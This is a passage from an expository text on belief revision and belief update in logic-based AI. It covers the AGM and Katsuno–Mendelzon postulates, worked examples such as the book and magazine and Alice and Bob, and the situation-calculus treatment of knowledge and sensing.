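8. It gives all the beliefs that follow in this way, provided that ψ does not contradict the result of revising by φ.

By postulates 3 and 4, an agent whose beliefs are consistent with new information φ simply adds φ to them. She rules out the states in which φ is false, as in the observation step of filtering. If φ contradicts her beliefs, filtering would leave her with no belief state, and revision has to produce a new one.

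A plausibility ordering does this. Rank all states from most to least believable, with the states in b tied at the top, and write S(φ) for the set of states in which φ is true. Then

b * φ = the most plausible states in S(φ).

If φ is true in some of the states in b, those are the most plausible φ-states. Otherwise the agent turns to the most plausible φ-states among those she had ruled out, for instance one in which John and Pedro are not compatriots. Postulates 7 and 8 hold because, if any of the most plausible φ-states satisfy ψ, they are the most plausible states that satisfy both φ and ψ. Conversely, every operation that satisfies the eight postulates corresponds to a ranking of this kind. There is one ranking for the belief state as a whole, so an agent with different beliefs may rank the states differently.

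### The book and the magazine

The same question came up in practical work on databases. Herzig's *Logics for belief base updating* describes a database as having two functions, ASK for answering questions and TELL for taking in new information. TELL is much harder to define. Early systems rejected any information that contradicted the database, so if the database listed a lamp as on, they could not record that someone had just turned it off.

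Marianne Winslett proposed the possible models approach in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988). The paper criticised an earlier method by Ginsberg and Smith, which keeps as many formulas of the old description as the new fact allows. Winslett argued that this method fails to distinguish the state of the world from the description of that state. For example, the two formulas "door open" and "lamp on" describe the same state as the single formula "door open ∧ lamp on". If someone closes the door, the method keeps "lamp on" in the first case, but in the second it discards the whole formula, including the information about the lamp.

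Winslett defined update on states instead of formulas. Let diff(s, t) be the set of fluents whose values differ between states s and t. Updating a single state s by φ gives every state t in S(φ) for which no t′ in S(φ) makes diff(s, t′) a proper subset of diff(s, t). Updating a belief state gives the union of the results for its states.

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon explained how update differs from revision in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991). Their best-known example involves a book and a magazine, and Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Madalinska-Bugaj credit it to Winslett in *The PMA and Relativizing Change for Action Update*. An agent knows that exactly one of the two objects is on the floor, but not which one. Her belief state is therefore {(book, no magazine), (no book, magazine)}, where each pair lists what is on the floor. She then learns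 that the book is on the floor.

Suppose first that a friend has looked through the window and seen the book on the floor. Nothing in the room has changed, so this is a case for revision. Only (book, no magazine) fits the report, so the agent concludes that the magazine is not on the floor.

Now suppose that a robot has gone in and put the book on the floor. She has to update each state:

| Old state | Closest state with the book on the floor | Fluents that change |
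|---|---|---|
| book, no magazine | book, no magazine | none |
| no book, magazine | book, magazine | book |

After the update, she believes that the book is on the floor and has no opinion about the magazine, which is right because the robot did not touch the magazine. If she used revision, she would conclude that the magazine is not on the floor, even though it may have been there all along.

As Aravanis (2021) recounts, Katsuno and Mendelzon did not think the example refuted AGM. They argued that AGM's revision operations were never meant for such cases, and that a change in the world itself requires a different operation. Most database changes, such as giving an employee a 5% raise, are of this kind, as are the effects of a robot's actions.

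### Eight postulates for update

Katsuno and Mendelzon wrote their own list of postulates. Here b and c stand both for belief states and for the formulas that describe them:

| | Postulate | In words |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | b ⋄ φ implies φ | The agent believes the news. |
| U2 | If b implies φ, then b ⋄ φ = b | News that she already believes changes nothing. |
| U3 | If neither b nor φ is contradictory, neither is b ⋄ φ | Any state can change into one in which φ is true. |
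| U4 | Equivalent beliefs and equivalent news give equivalent results | Only the content matters, not the wording. |
| U5 | (b ⋄ φ) ∧ ψ implies b ⋄ (φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ is true in a possible result of φ, that is also a possible result of "φ and ψ". |
| U6 | If b ⋄ φ implies ψ and b ⋄ ψ implies φ, then b ⋄ φ = b ⋄ ψ | If each of two changes brings the other with it, they have the same result. |
| U7 | If b has only one member, (b ⋄ φ) ∧ (b ⋄ ψ) implies b ⋄ (φ ∨ ψ) | From a known state, anything that could result from φ and also from ψ could result from "φ or ψ". |
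| U8 | (b ∨ c) ⋄ φ = (b ⋄ φ) ∨ (c ⋄ φ) | An agent who is unsure whether b or c is right updates both and keeps both results. |

They then proved that an operation satisfies all eight exactly when each state s has its own closeness ordering, in which s is closer to itself than any other state is, and

b ⋄ φ = the union, over all s in b, of the states in S(φ) that are closest to s.

The ordering may leave some pairs of states incomparable. If we replace U6 and U7 with a stronger postulate, U9, the ordering must rank every pair.

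The orderings make U5 and U7 easier to understand. Adding the condition ψ to the new information φ only removes states from consideration, so a ψ-state that was among the closest φ-states is still among the closest, as U5 requires. If a state is among the closest φ-states and also among the closest ψ-states, no state satisfying either formula is closer, which gives U7.

In Winslett's ordering, t is closer to s than t′ is if diff(s, t) is a proper subset of diff(s, t′). Kenneth Forbus's 1989 ordering counts the fluents that change. But closeness need not depend on how much changes. Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* gives the example of an employee, Fred, who earns $40,000 at job level N and works in either Purchasing or Finance. The agent learns that he now earns $50,000. In Purchasing, raises are common and promotions rare, so in the closest state he is still at level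 N. In Finance, a raise that large comes only with a promotion, so in the closest state he is at level N+1. After the update, the agent doesn't know Fred's department or level but believes that if he is in Finance, he has been promoted. Winslett's ordering can't give this result, because in either department a raise alone changes only some of the fluents that a raise with a promotion changes.

### One state at a time

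U8 separates update from revision. No operation can satisfy U1, U3, U8 and AGM postulate 4 together. The agent in the earlier example knows that exactly one of the two objects is on the floor. When she hears that the book is there, postulate 4 leaves only (book, no magazine). By U8, this must be the union of the results of updating each old state separately, and by U3, updating (no book, magazine) must yield at least one state. That state can only be (book, no magazine).

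Suppose instead that she had started out believing that the magazine was on the floor and the book might be. After the same news, postulate 4 leaves her with only (book, magazine). By the same reasoning, (no book, magazine) must turn into (book, magazine). Under U8, the outcome for a state can't depend on which other states she considered possible, so the two results contradict each other.

In revision, the states in b are candidates for the actual state. The friend's report fits only one of the two, so it is evidence for that one. In update, each state in b is a possible starting point. The book being on the floor now is no evidence of where it was before the robot came in, so every starting point is kept. Update is therefore a form of progression, in which R_a(s) consists of the φ-states closest to s.

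Revision and update differ most clearly when the new information neither follows from the agent's beliefs nor contradicts them, as in the example. They also differ when her beliefs are already contradictory. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, points out that revision by a consistent φ then restores consistency, but update doesn't. No state satisfies contradictory beliefs, so update has no states to start from.

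An update must account for every state the world might have been in, so its result can be hard to write down. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give an example from description logics, which describe classes of things and are usually less expressive than first-order logic. Suppose a database records that all of Mary's children are happy, but not whether Peter is her child. Peter then becomes unhappy. The correct result is that each of Mary's children is either happy or Peter. The basic description logic, ALC, can't express this because it has no way to describe the class whose only member is Peter.

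### Testing the postulates

U2 turns the law of inertia into a strict rule, and Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues object that this excludes states that change by themselves. For example, a latch with a spring stays up only while someone holds it. Suppose an agent believes that the latch is up and then receives news that she already believes, such as that the suitcase is closed. U2 requires her to go on believing that the latch is up, even if nobody is holding it. U2 also leads to the same mistake about coin tosses as plain minimisation. "Heads or tails" is true in every state, so under U2 a tossed coin could never turn over.

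Updating with a disjunction can give the wrong result even when the disjunction is informative. Suppose that neither the book nor the magazine is on the floor, and a robot then puts down the book, the magazine or both, so the agent updates with book ∨ magazine. In Winslett's approach, the agent concludes that *exactly one* of them is on the floor, because putting down both would change more than necessary.

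This does not depend on Winslett's choice of ordering. Suppose an update by book ∨ magazine allows both objects to end up on the floor. Then by U5, both being on the floor is also a possible result of updating by (book ∨ magazine) ∧ book, which is equivalent to book. But if the news is only that the robot put down the book, the magazine should stay where it was. So an operation that satisfies U5 and handles the simple case correctly has to treat "or" as "exactly one".

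Minimal change's "exactly one" answer is sometimes sensible, but not for the robot's task, even though the formula is the same. If someone reports that at least one of the two has fallen on the floor, it is reasonable to guess that only one has. The robot's task provides no basis for that guess.

Several researchers therefore gave up minimal change and based update on forgetting. The agent first forgets the values of the fluents that φ is about, and then adds φ. To forget a fluent p in a formula, we join two copies of the formula with "or", one with "true" in place of p and the other with "false". In the book and magazine example, b is

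(book ∧ ¬magazine) ∨ (¬book ∧ magazine).

Replacing "book" with "true" leaves ¬magazine, and replacing it with "false" leaves magazine. Forgetting "book" therefore gives ¬magazine ∨ magazine, which is always true, so adding the news gives just "book", as in Winslett's approach. For the robot that puts down the book, the magazine or both, forgetting both fluents and adding the news correctly gives book ∨ magazine.

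Doherty and colleagues showed that an update should not forget every fluent the news mentions, because some may be redundant. For example, the formula (book ∧ magazine) ∨ (book ∧ ¬magazine) mentions the magazine but is equivalent to "book". Forgetting both fluents would erase what the agent knows about the magazine merely because of the wording. They therefore remove redundant fluents from the news first. They found the same flaw in several temporal logics that rely on occlusion, which marks the fluents that may change and so plays much the same role as forgetting.

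Their operation satisfies U1, U3, U4 and U8 but not U2, U5, U6 or U7, and they defend the failures with examples. Suppose only the magazine is on the floor. The vague action has the effect book ∨ magazine, and an idle action has a tautology as its effect. After the idle action, the agent still believes that the magazine is on the floor, and therefore believes book ∨ magazine. The tautology is true after any action, so each action's result implies the other's effect. U6 then requires the two actions to have the same result, which means the vague action could not change anything here.

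Forgetting can discard too much. If an agent believes the book is on the floor and then hears that the robot has put down the book or the magazine, the agent forgets where the book was, even though putting things down does not pick anything up. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues report a refinement that treats a fluent and its negation separately.

General laws about the world bring back the ramification problem. The simplest way to respect a law in Winslett's approach is to consider only the states in which it is true. In the suitcase example, this leads to the familiar tie between the case opening and latch 2 dropping. Doherty and colleagues break the tie with a causal rule by which the latches cause the case to open.

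Herzig and Rifi (1999), in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, compared the strength and computational complexity of ten update operations from the literature and checked them against the postulates. Most of the ten violate most of the postulates. Herzig and Rifi mainly blame the postulates, and consider all but one of the violated ones undesirable. They also examined whether each operation avoids turning "or" into "exactly one" and how it handles general laws. They found only two of the ten satisfactory. Winslett's and Forbus's operations satisfy all eight postulates, so they fail the test for "or".

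Most of the ten operations violate the postulates, but this alone is weak evidence against the postulates, since some of the designers had abandoned minimal change on purpose. The examples are stronger evidence against the postulates that encode minimal change. They don't count against U8, because an operation based on forgetting still updates state by state.

### One semantics for both

For a single belief state, the two kinds of change are more alike than the book and magazine example suggests. Bonanno compared the AGM postulates with the stronger version of the update postulates, which includes U9. Most of them coincide, and AGM postulate 3 follows from the update postulates. The only remaining differences are that AGM postulate 4 is a stronger form of U2 and AGM postulate 8 is a stronger form of U9.

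Bonanno's semantics uses a selection function that takes a state s and a non-empty set of states E and returns the members of E closest to s. The agent believes ψ after the news φ if, for each state she considered possible, ψ is true in all the closest φ-states. In other words, she already believed the conditional "if φ, then ψ".

In Bonanno's example, an agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, and believes their lights are either both on or both off. Motion switches a light on, and it stays on until someone turns it off by hand. In one version, she sees a photograph showing that the light in B is on and concludes that the light in A is on too. In the other, she watches a robot enter B and still can't tell whether the light in A is on. Bonanno models both versions with the same states and initial beliefs but different selection functions. When both lights are off, the closest state with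 B's light on is, in the photograph version, the one where both are on and, in the robot version, the one where only B's is on.

He proved that models of this kind cover all AGM revision functions and all Katsuno–Mendelzon update functions. Revision and update differ only in two properties of the selection function, which are stronger for revision. This confirms a 1996 finding by Pavlos Peppas and colleagues that, for a fixed belief state, revising is "much the same as updating".

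The result does not conflict with the proof that U8 and AGM postulate 4 are incompatible given U1 and U3, because that proof compares two belief states. If b is fixed, we can choose a closeness ordering in which the magazine leaves the floor when the book arrives, so update gives the same answer as revision. For another belief state, we would need another ordering. Changing the ordering with the belief state is strange if closeness represents how the world can change, because where the magazine ends up should not depend on what someone believes about it. U8 rules this out by giving each state one ordering for all belief states. Bonanno leaves U8 out of his axioms because he regards it as a condition on the semantics.

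Bonanno also uses his semantics to question the usual view that revision and update are responses to new information. An agent can believe that if the light in B is on, the light in A is on too, without receiving any new information. On this reading, the postulates describe what she would believe on a supposition, which may differ from what she would believe after learning that the supposition is true.

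### Changes that cannot happen

By U3, any state can change into one in which the news is true. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues object that a dead person cannot become alive. In *Credible Models of Belief Update*, Fermé, Konieczny and colleagues (2023) consider this the most serious fault in the theory and correct it by giving each state s a set C_s of states that it can credibly change into. The update selects the closest φ-states within C_s. They prove that these operations are exactly those that satisfy all the postulates except U3.

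Their example is a cup that was on a table, intact and not empty. The agent thinks that it is either still there or has fallen to the floor, in which case it is empty and may be broken. A broken cup is always empty and can't become whole again. A reliable friend then reports that the cup is not empty. The three possible states lead to different results:

- If the cup was on the table, nothing has changed.
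- If it was on the floor and intact, someone has refilled it there.
- If it was broken, no credible change makes the report true, so this state contributes nothing.

The agent concludes that the cup is not broken. In the book and magazine example, the news was no evidence about the past because U3 guaranteed every starting point a successor. Without U3, an update can rule out starting points. If it rules out all of them, the agent is left with contradictory beliefs. Fermé and colleagues accept this as a sign that her earlier beliefs were wrong and that she needs to revise them rather than update them.

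If the news is a prediction, ruling out states is a mistake. Suppose the agent has sent a robot to fill the cup and nobody has reported anything. If the cup is broken, the robot will fail and the cup will stay as it was, so she should keep the state in which it is broken. Fermé and colleagues define a second operation that leaves a state unchanged if it has no credible successor. This operation satisfies U3 but not U1, because the agent doesn't always end up believing the news. It satisfies a weaker postulate instead of U1, that an update from a single known state either makes the news true or changes nothing. The two operations match the two conventions for an action that can't be executed in some state, dropping the state or assuming that it stays the same.

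Aravanis and Koutras (2026), in *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update*, give the robot a task with two parts, to move the cup to the table and fill it. If the cup is broken and on the floor, the robot can do only the first part. The four operations treat this state differently:

| Operation | What becomes of the broken cup |
|---|---|
| Katsuno–Mendelzon update | It is on the table, broken and not empty, which is impossible. |
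| Credibility-limited update | The state drops out. |
| Credibility-limited update that keeps the state | It is still on the floor, empty. |
| Selective update | It is on the table, empty. |

For each state separately, selective update first replaces the new information with a weaker formula that follows from it. In a state where the cup is broken, for example, "the cup is on the table and not empty" becomes "the cup is on the table". If the full information is credible from a state, it must stay unchanged.

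This weakens several postulates. U1 can't hold in full, because the agent may accept only part of the news. It now requires that, for a single known state, the agent accepts some consequence of the news, and that updating by this consequence gives the same result as updating by the news itself. U5 compares an update by φ with an update by "φ and ψ", and U7 similarly involves "φ or ψ". These comparisons fail if φ is weakened in one update but not the other, so both postulates now apply only where the agent accepts the news in full. U3 no longer holds, because even the weakened news may be impossible from some state. Aravanis and Koutras also define a narrower class of operations that restores U3 by requiring the weakened news to be credible.

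The postulates do not determine which part of the task the robot carries out. Aravanis and Koutras consider requiring the strongest credible consequence of the news. But "the cup is on the table and not empty, or it is on the floor, empty and broken" also follows from the news, and no stronger consequence is credible unless it replaces the second half with some other state. With this choice, the cup stays on the floor. The modeller therefore has to list "on the table" and "not empty" as separate parts of the task, because a formula taken only up to logical equivalence does not specify how the task divides into parts.

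## Belief update as the effect of an action, 1994 to 2007

In the cup examples, the formula φ in b ⋄ φ was a friend's report in one case and a robot's task in the other. Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates do not distinguish between the two. In the 1990s and 2000s, several researchers compared update with theories of action and found that it suits the task but not the report. Updating by φ computes the effects of an action that makes φ true, whereas observing φ requires a different operation, even if the world has changed in the meantime.

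### An action for every formula

Del Val and Shoham derived Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates from a formal theory of action in 1992, as they recount in *Deriving Properties of Belief Update from Theories of Action (II)* (1993). For each belief state b and formula φ, they defined an action and specified only that φ is true after someone performs it in b. The law of inertia determined the rest. In the 1993 paper they generalised the theory so that it matched Katsuno and Mendelzon's update operations one to one. They also relaxed their construction in several ways, each corresponding to one postulate, and argued that some reasonable operations fall outside the Katsuno–Mendelzon family.

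Boutilier objected to the invented actions, because agents usually know something about real events and how plausible they are. In one of his examples, an expected truck does not arrive at a warehouse, perhaps because of snow on Route 1 or a breakdown. If snow is the more plausible explanation, the agent should also expect the other trucks that use Route 1 to be delayed, which is much more than a minimal change in its beliefs.

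In his own model, the agent takes each state in b and looks for the most plausible events that could have made φ true. She then predicts what else these events would have changed in that state. This is how she concludes that Fred has had a promotion if he works in Finance, but only a raise if he works in Purchasing. The operation satisfies all eight postulates under two assumptions:

- In every state, the most plausible event is that nothing happens. This gives U2.
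- From every state, some event could make any consistent φ true. This gives U3, U5 and U8.

One can guarantee that such an event exists by adding a "miracle", which is less plausible than any other event and can lead to any state. Boutilier doubted that this was reasonable. Suppose that nobody in Finance can earn more than $80,000, and the agent learns that Fred now earns $90,000. She should conclude that he works in Purchasing. If miracles are possible, she must also consider the possibility that he works in Finance and his salary rose inexplicably.

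### Explanations that change older beliefs

Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, lets the agent weigh her earlier beliefs against the plausibility of events. Each state has a rank, which is 0 for the states in b and higher for states she finds harder to believe. Events and their possible outcomes have ranks too. An explanation consists of a starting state s, an event e and an outcome t, and

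rank of the explanation = rank of s + rank of e in s + rank of t as an outcome of e in s.

After observing φ, the agent takes the lowest-ranked explanations in which φ ends up true, and believes whatever is true in all their outcomes.

In Boutilier's example, an agent believes that her book is on the patio (rank 0), though she may have left it indoors (rank 1). The book and the grass were dry when she last looked. It may have rained since (rank 1), or the sprinkler may have come on (rank 2). Rain wets the grass and anything on the patio, but the sprinkler wets only the grass. There are four ways for the grass to have become wet:

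| Book | Event | Rank | Book afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the patio | rain | 0 + 1 = 1 | wet |
| on the patio | sprinkler | 0 + 2 = 2 | dry |
| indoors | rain | 1 + 1 = 2 | dry |
| indoors | sprinkler | 1 + 2 = 3 | dry |

If she sees wet grass, she concludes that it rained and that her book is wet. If she also learns that the book is dry, two explanations tie at rank 2, and she no longer knows where the book is. If the sprinkler had rank 3, she would conclude that the book had been indoors all along. Plain update could not produce this conclusion, because it starts only from the states in b, and the book is on the patio in all of them.

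Boutilier proved that revision is the special case in which the only possible event is that nothing happens. Plain update is the special case in which all states outside b are impossible and the agent chooses the best explanation separately for each starting state. Boutilier gave only the first condition, which is not quite enough because his rule compares explanations that begin in different states. In the book and magazine example, "the book was on the floor already" needs no event, so it is preferred to "someone put the book there". The agent would then conclude that the magazine is not on the floor, which is the result of revision.

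### Ranking histories

Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* (1999), rank whole histories of the world by plausibility. The agent rules out the histories that conflict with her observations and believes whatever is true in the most plausible of the rest. Friedman and Halpern showed that both revision and update can work in this way, with different assumptions about which histories are possible and how to rank them. Update requires these assumptions:

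- Every sequence of states is possible, including one in which a person is dead and later alive.
- If two histories are the same up to some moment, the one with the smaller change at that moment is more plausible, whatever happens later.
- An observation carries no information beyond the fact that it is true.

An earlier version of their work, *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994), warned that such assumptions may limit the usefulness of update in AI. For instance, observations often carry extra information. Someone trekking in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston may also have learned that Nepal has cable television.

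The rule for ranking histories favours those in which unusual events happen as late as possible, as chronological minimisation does, and leads to a similar mistake. In an example that Friedman and Halpern credit to Boutilier, a woman parks her car with a full tank at time 1 and is indoors at time 2. At time 3 she finds the car where she left it, and at time 4 she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband, who has a key, may have used the car while she was indoors, but update implies that the fuel disappeared between times 3 and 4. By U2, updating by something she already believes changes nothing, so her belief state at time 3 is the same as at time 1 and does not reflect the time she spent indoors.

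Friedman and Halpern acknowledged that this result depends partly on how they represent update, since Katsuno and Mendelzon's semantics covers only one change at a time. They also proved that an agent's beliefs remain correct after an update if they were correct before it and no state that fits the new information is closer to the old state than the actual new state is. They thought databases might meet this condition, but considered it less plausible for an agent reasoning about actions.

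Friedman and Halpern also questioned the usual view that revision is for a static world and update for a changing one. They argued that revision only requires the propositions to be static. "The block is on the table" can become false, but "the block is on the table at time 0" cannot. We can therefore use revision in a changing world by attaching a time to every fluent. Friedman and Halpern translated update into this language and found that it became almost a case of revision. The main difference is that the resulting ranking of histories may leave some pairs incomparable, which some variants of revision also allow.

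### "Make φ true"

If revision can deal with a changing world, we need another account of what update is for. Lang, in *Belief Update Revisited* (2007), found one in U8. A belief state b is the union of its single states, so by U8

b ⋄ φ = the union of {s} ⋄ φ over all s in b.

This is the formula for progression, with {s} ⋄ φ in place of R_a(s). Any operation that satisfies U8 is therefore progression by an action, and the other postulates describe this action. By U1, φ is true in all the action's outcomes. By U2, the action leaves a state unchanged if φ is already true in it. By U3, the action is executable in every state if φ is consistent.

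Lang calls this action "make φ true". He imagines an agent who knows only that the actual state is in b. The agent sends out a robot to find out the actual state and change it so that φ is true. The robot never reports back, so for the agent the action is purely physical. The update operation determines the rules the robot follows. In Winslett's approach, for example, the robot must not change more fluents than necessary.

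### Alice and Bob

Lang's main example shows what goes wrong if φ is an observation. An agent believes that either Alice or Bob is in the office, but not both, and that people who are in the office tend to stay there. She then sees Bob leave. Since Bob was in, Alice was not, so the agent should conclude that the office is now empty. Updating by ¬bob gives a different result:

```
(alice ↔ ¬bob) ⋄ ¬bob
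  = ((alice ∧ ¬bob) ⋄ ¬bob) ∨ ((¬alice ∧ bob) ⋄ ¬bob)     by U8
  = (alice ∧ ¬bob) ∨ (¬alice ∧ ¬bob)
  = ¬bob
```

The state with Alice in and Bob out already satisfies ¬bob, so by U2 it stays as it is. The agent therefore has no opinion about whether Alice is in. To conclude that Alice is absent, the agent would have to drop this state, which U3 forbids, or suppose that Alice leaves the office whenever someone makes sure that Bob is out.

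Revision gives the right answer if each fluent is indexed by time. The agent believes that exactly one of alice_1 and bob_1 is true, and that neither person's whereabouts change, so alice_1 ↔ alice_2 and bob_1 ↔ bob_2. When the agent sees Bob leave, it learns bob_1 ∧ ¬bob_2. This contradicts only the belief that Bob's whereabouts do not change, so the agent gives that up and keeps the rest. From bob_1 it infers ¬alice_1, and from ¬alice_1 it infers ¬alice_2.

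We can compare this with two other cases by listing the histories in which exactly one person is in at time 1 and Bob is out at time 2:

| Alice | Bob | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| stays in | stays out | 0 |
| leaves | stays out | 1 |
| stays out | leaves | 1 |
| arrives | leaves | 2 |

- If the agent sees Bob leave, only the histories in which he leaves remain. The one with fewer changes is the one in which Alice stays out, so the agent believes that Alice is absent.
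- If she merely meets Bob in the street, all four histories are possible. In the one with no changes, Alice is in the office.
- If she has sent a robot to make sure that Bob is out, she takes the history with the fewest changes for each starting state. Alice stays in, or she stays out and Bob leaves, so the agent doesn't know whether Alice is in.

Only the robot's case is an update. Lang expected the agent to reach the same conclusion whether it sees Bob leave or only sees that he is out. But if people tend to stay where they are, the agent should reach opposite conclusions in these two cases. The formula ¬bob is true at time 2 in all the cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

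In another of Lang's examples, Alice heads the computer science laboratory and Bob the mathematics laboratory. On Tuesday the agent learns that one of them has resigned, and on Wednesday that Charles now heads mathematics. Using revision with dates, she concludes that Bob resigned and that Alice is still in her post. If she uses update on Wednesday, she does not know whether Alice is still in her post, because the update corresponds to an order to replace Bob with Charles.

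### Which actions are updates

Lang also determined which actions have the form "make φ true" for some formula φ and some operation that satisfies all eight postulates. They are the actions that meet two conditions:

- The action is executable in every state.
- Each of its outcomes is a state that the same action would leave unchanged.

Turning a lamp off meets both conditions, since turning it off again does nothing. Pressing a toggle switch does not meet both, because every press changes the lamp's state and a second press undoes the first. Tossing a coin fails for a similar reason, and so does giving an employee a 5% raise, because a second raise would increase her salary again. If a database contains her current salary, it can replace the raise with an update by the new amount, but this does not work if the current salary is unknown.

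"Bob leaves the office" fails because he cannot leave if he is already out, which explains why update could not handle the example. Progression by this action drops the state in which Bob is out, keeping only the one in which he was in and Alice was not. Dropping a state can be a mistake when an agent is planning an action, but here the agent has seen the action happen.

Some actions that meet the conditions are unnatural as updates. One example is shooting in the Yale story, where a shot empties the gun and kills Fred if the gun was loaded. Shooting is executable in every state, and a second shot changes nothing because the gun is then empty. In Lang's construction, φ is true in exactly the states that the action leaves unchanged, so shooting is the update "make the gun unloaded". This requires that, of the states in which the gun is unloaded, the closest to the one in which Fred is alive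 and the gun is loaded is the one in which he is dead. Lang's theorem guarantees that such a closeness ordering exists, but someone who didn't already know what a shot does might not think of it.

The condition on outcomes follows from U1 and U2 together, since U1 makes φ true after the action and U2 requires the action to leave every state where φ is true unchanged. If we give up U2, any action that is executable everywhere becomes an update by a tautology, with the action's outcomes as the closest states. This construction violates U2, because a tautology is already true before the action, and not U3, as Lang states.

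### Reversing an update

If update is progression, it should have counterparts to the weak and strong pre-images of an action. Lang defines two such reverse updates of a formula ψ by φ. The weak reverse update gives the states from which making φ true might lead to ψ, and the strong one gives the states from which it must.

His example uses Winslett's approach and the order to make sure that the book or the magazine is on the floor. Let ψ be "the book is on the floor":

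| State before | Possible states after | Might the book be on the floor? | Must it be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| both on the floor | both | yes | yes |
| only the book | only the book | yes | yes |
| only the magazine | only the magazine | no | no |
| neither | only the book, or only the magazine | yes | no |

The weak reverse update is book ∨ ¬magazine, and the strong one is book. If the agent finds the book on the floor after the robot has carried out the order, she can infer that either the book was there before or neither object was. If she is planning and wants the book on the floor, the order is certain to succeed only if the book is already there. If neither object is on the floor, the robot might choose the magazine.

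The two reverse updates treat "or" differently. The order might lead to "book or magazine" from exactly those states where it might lead to "book" or might lead to "magazine". But from the state with neither on the floor, the order must lead to "book or magazine", although it need not lead to either one in particular. So splitting a goal into alternatives and solving each one separately can miss states from which a plan is safe.

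### Where update applies

According to Lang, update is for problems that, in Sandewall's terms, are like those in the class K-IA, which PMON handles correctly, except that they include no observations after the start.

Within these limits, update is a convenient way to predict the results of an action with an imprecise effect, such as putting down either the book or the magazine. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues point out that STRIPS operators correspond to updates by conjunctions of fluents and negated fluents. Update allows any formula as an effect, whereas action languages also allow conditional effects, simultaneous actions and static laws. In *Updates, actions, and planning* (2001), Herzig, Lang and colleagues combined the two approaches by using updates for simple actions and building conditional, nondeterministic and concurrent actions from them.

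The choice of update operation affects how easily a program can use it. For operations based on forgetting, Lang gives a short translation into formulas with time stamps. If the only other fluent is the lamp, the order to put the book or the magazine on the floor becomes

(book_(t+1) ∨ magazine_(t+1)) ∧ (lamp_(t+1) ↔ lamp_t).

Winslett's approach has no translation of this kind that stays reasonably short for every formula, unless a hierarchy of complexity classes collapses, which researchers consider very unlikely.

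Lang blames some of the misuse of update on Katsuno and Mendelzon's phrase about a world "described by its changes", which suggests that φ could be an observation of a change. Fermé and colleagues' example, in which a friend reports that the cup is not empty, has the same problem. Their operation keeps the state in which the cup fell and someone refilled it on the floor. If the agent treated the report as an observation, she would prefer the explanation that the cup never left the table, unless she had reason to expect a refill.

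An agent who receives feedback can still use update for the physical part of an action and then revise the result by what she observes. If the observation fits none of the states she predicted, she must use revision to decide whether the action had an unexpected outcome or her earlier beliefs were wrong. In Boutilier's example, someone dips litmus paper into a beaker that she believes contains an acid or a base, and the paper turns green. Either the test has failed or the beaker contains something else, and she concludes whichever she finds more plausible.

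## Sensing, knowledge and mistaken belief in the situation calculus, 1985 to 2018

Moore's *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1980) had also used litmus paper to explain how an agent learns from a test. The agent sees only the colour of the paper. To conclude that a solution is acid, she must also know that someone has dipped the paper in it and how the colour depends on the solution.

One could add "the agent knows whether the solution is acid" to the effects of using litmus paper. But then the modeller would have to declare in advance which actions are tests, and of what. Moore wanted a program to work this out from the physical effects of the action. To do so, he took a definition from the logic of knowledge, that an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world compatible with her knowledge, and let situations serve as the possible worlds. We write K(s′, s) if an agent in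 situation s cannot rule out that she is in s′, and call s′ accessible from s. Then

Knows(P, s) ↔ ∀s′(K(s′, s) → P(s′)).

The accessible situations serve as the agent's belief state. Before the litmus test, the solution is acid in some of them and alkaline in others. After the agent dips the paper, it is red in the situations where the solution is acid and blue in those where it is alkaline. When she sees red, she rules out the situations in which the paper is blue. The solution is acid in all the others, so she now knows that it is acid, although no axiom mentions learning about acidity.

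### Knowing what to do

Moore was mainly interested in planning. *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (Moore 1985) argued that an agent has to consider whether she has the information to carry out a plan, and how to obtain any she lacks. For example, anyone can physically dial the combination of a safe, but only someone who knows the combination can open the safe that way.

Moore argued that to carry out a plan, an agent must know what action to take. In an example from *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), someone wants to telephone Smith. If Smith's number is 221-1111 in one accessible situation and 221-1112 in another, "dial Smith's number" refers to different actions in the two, and she doesn't know which to perform. After she looks up the number, the phrase refers to the same action in every accessible situation. Similarly, the conditional plan "if P,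 do A, otherwise do B" refers to A in some situations and to B in others, so she can carry it out only if she knows whether P is true. Green's program had the same problem when it returned the answer "i then j, or i then k".

McCarthy and Hayes had represented this kind of knowledge with a function for a person's idea of a safe's combination. Moore objected that every other term, such as "telephone number", would need a separate function. A single function for all terms would not work either, because if two safes had the same combination, a person's idea of one combination would have to be the same as her idea of the other. In Moore's theory, the two combinations can be equal in the actual situation and differ in other accessible situations.

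### Knowledge as a fluent

The frame problem applies to knowledge too. Dropping a cup shouldn't make the agent forget Smith's number, and a theory should not need a separate axiom for each such case. In 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque solved this by treating K as a fluent and giving it a successor state axiom like Reiter's. They published a fuller version in 2003. The axiom, in the form given by Scherl (2022), in *A situation-calculus model of knowledge and belief based on thinking about justifications*, is

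K(s″, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃s′ [s″ = do(a, s′) ∧ K(s′, s) ∧ Poss(a, s′) ∧ SR(a, s) = SR(a, s′)].

SR(a, s) is the sensing result of doing a in s. For an action that senses a fluent Q, it is "YES" if Q is true in s and "NO" otherwise. For a physical action it is always the same, for example "OK". The axiom has four conditions:

- **s″ = do(a, s′)**: every situation that is accessible afterwards results from the action she has just done, so she knows that she has done it.
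- **K(s′, s)**: that action took place in a situation she could not rule out before.
- **Poss(a, s′)**: the action was possible there. If she manages to drop the cup, she can rule out the situations in which she wasn't holding it.
- **SR(a, s) = SR(a, s′)**: the sensing result there is the same as the one she actually received.

In Scherl's example, three situations are accessible from S1, the actual one: S1 itself, S2 and S3. An object is intact in all three. Q is true in S1 and S3 and false in S2. The agent drops the object, which breaks it, and then senses Q:

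| | from S1 | from S2 | from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | intact, Q | intact, not Q | intact, Q |
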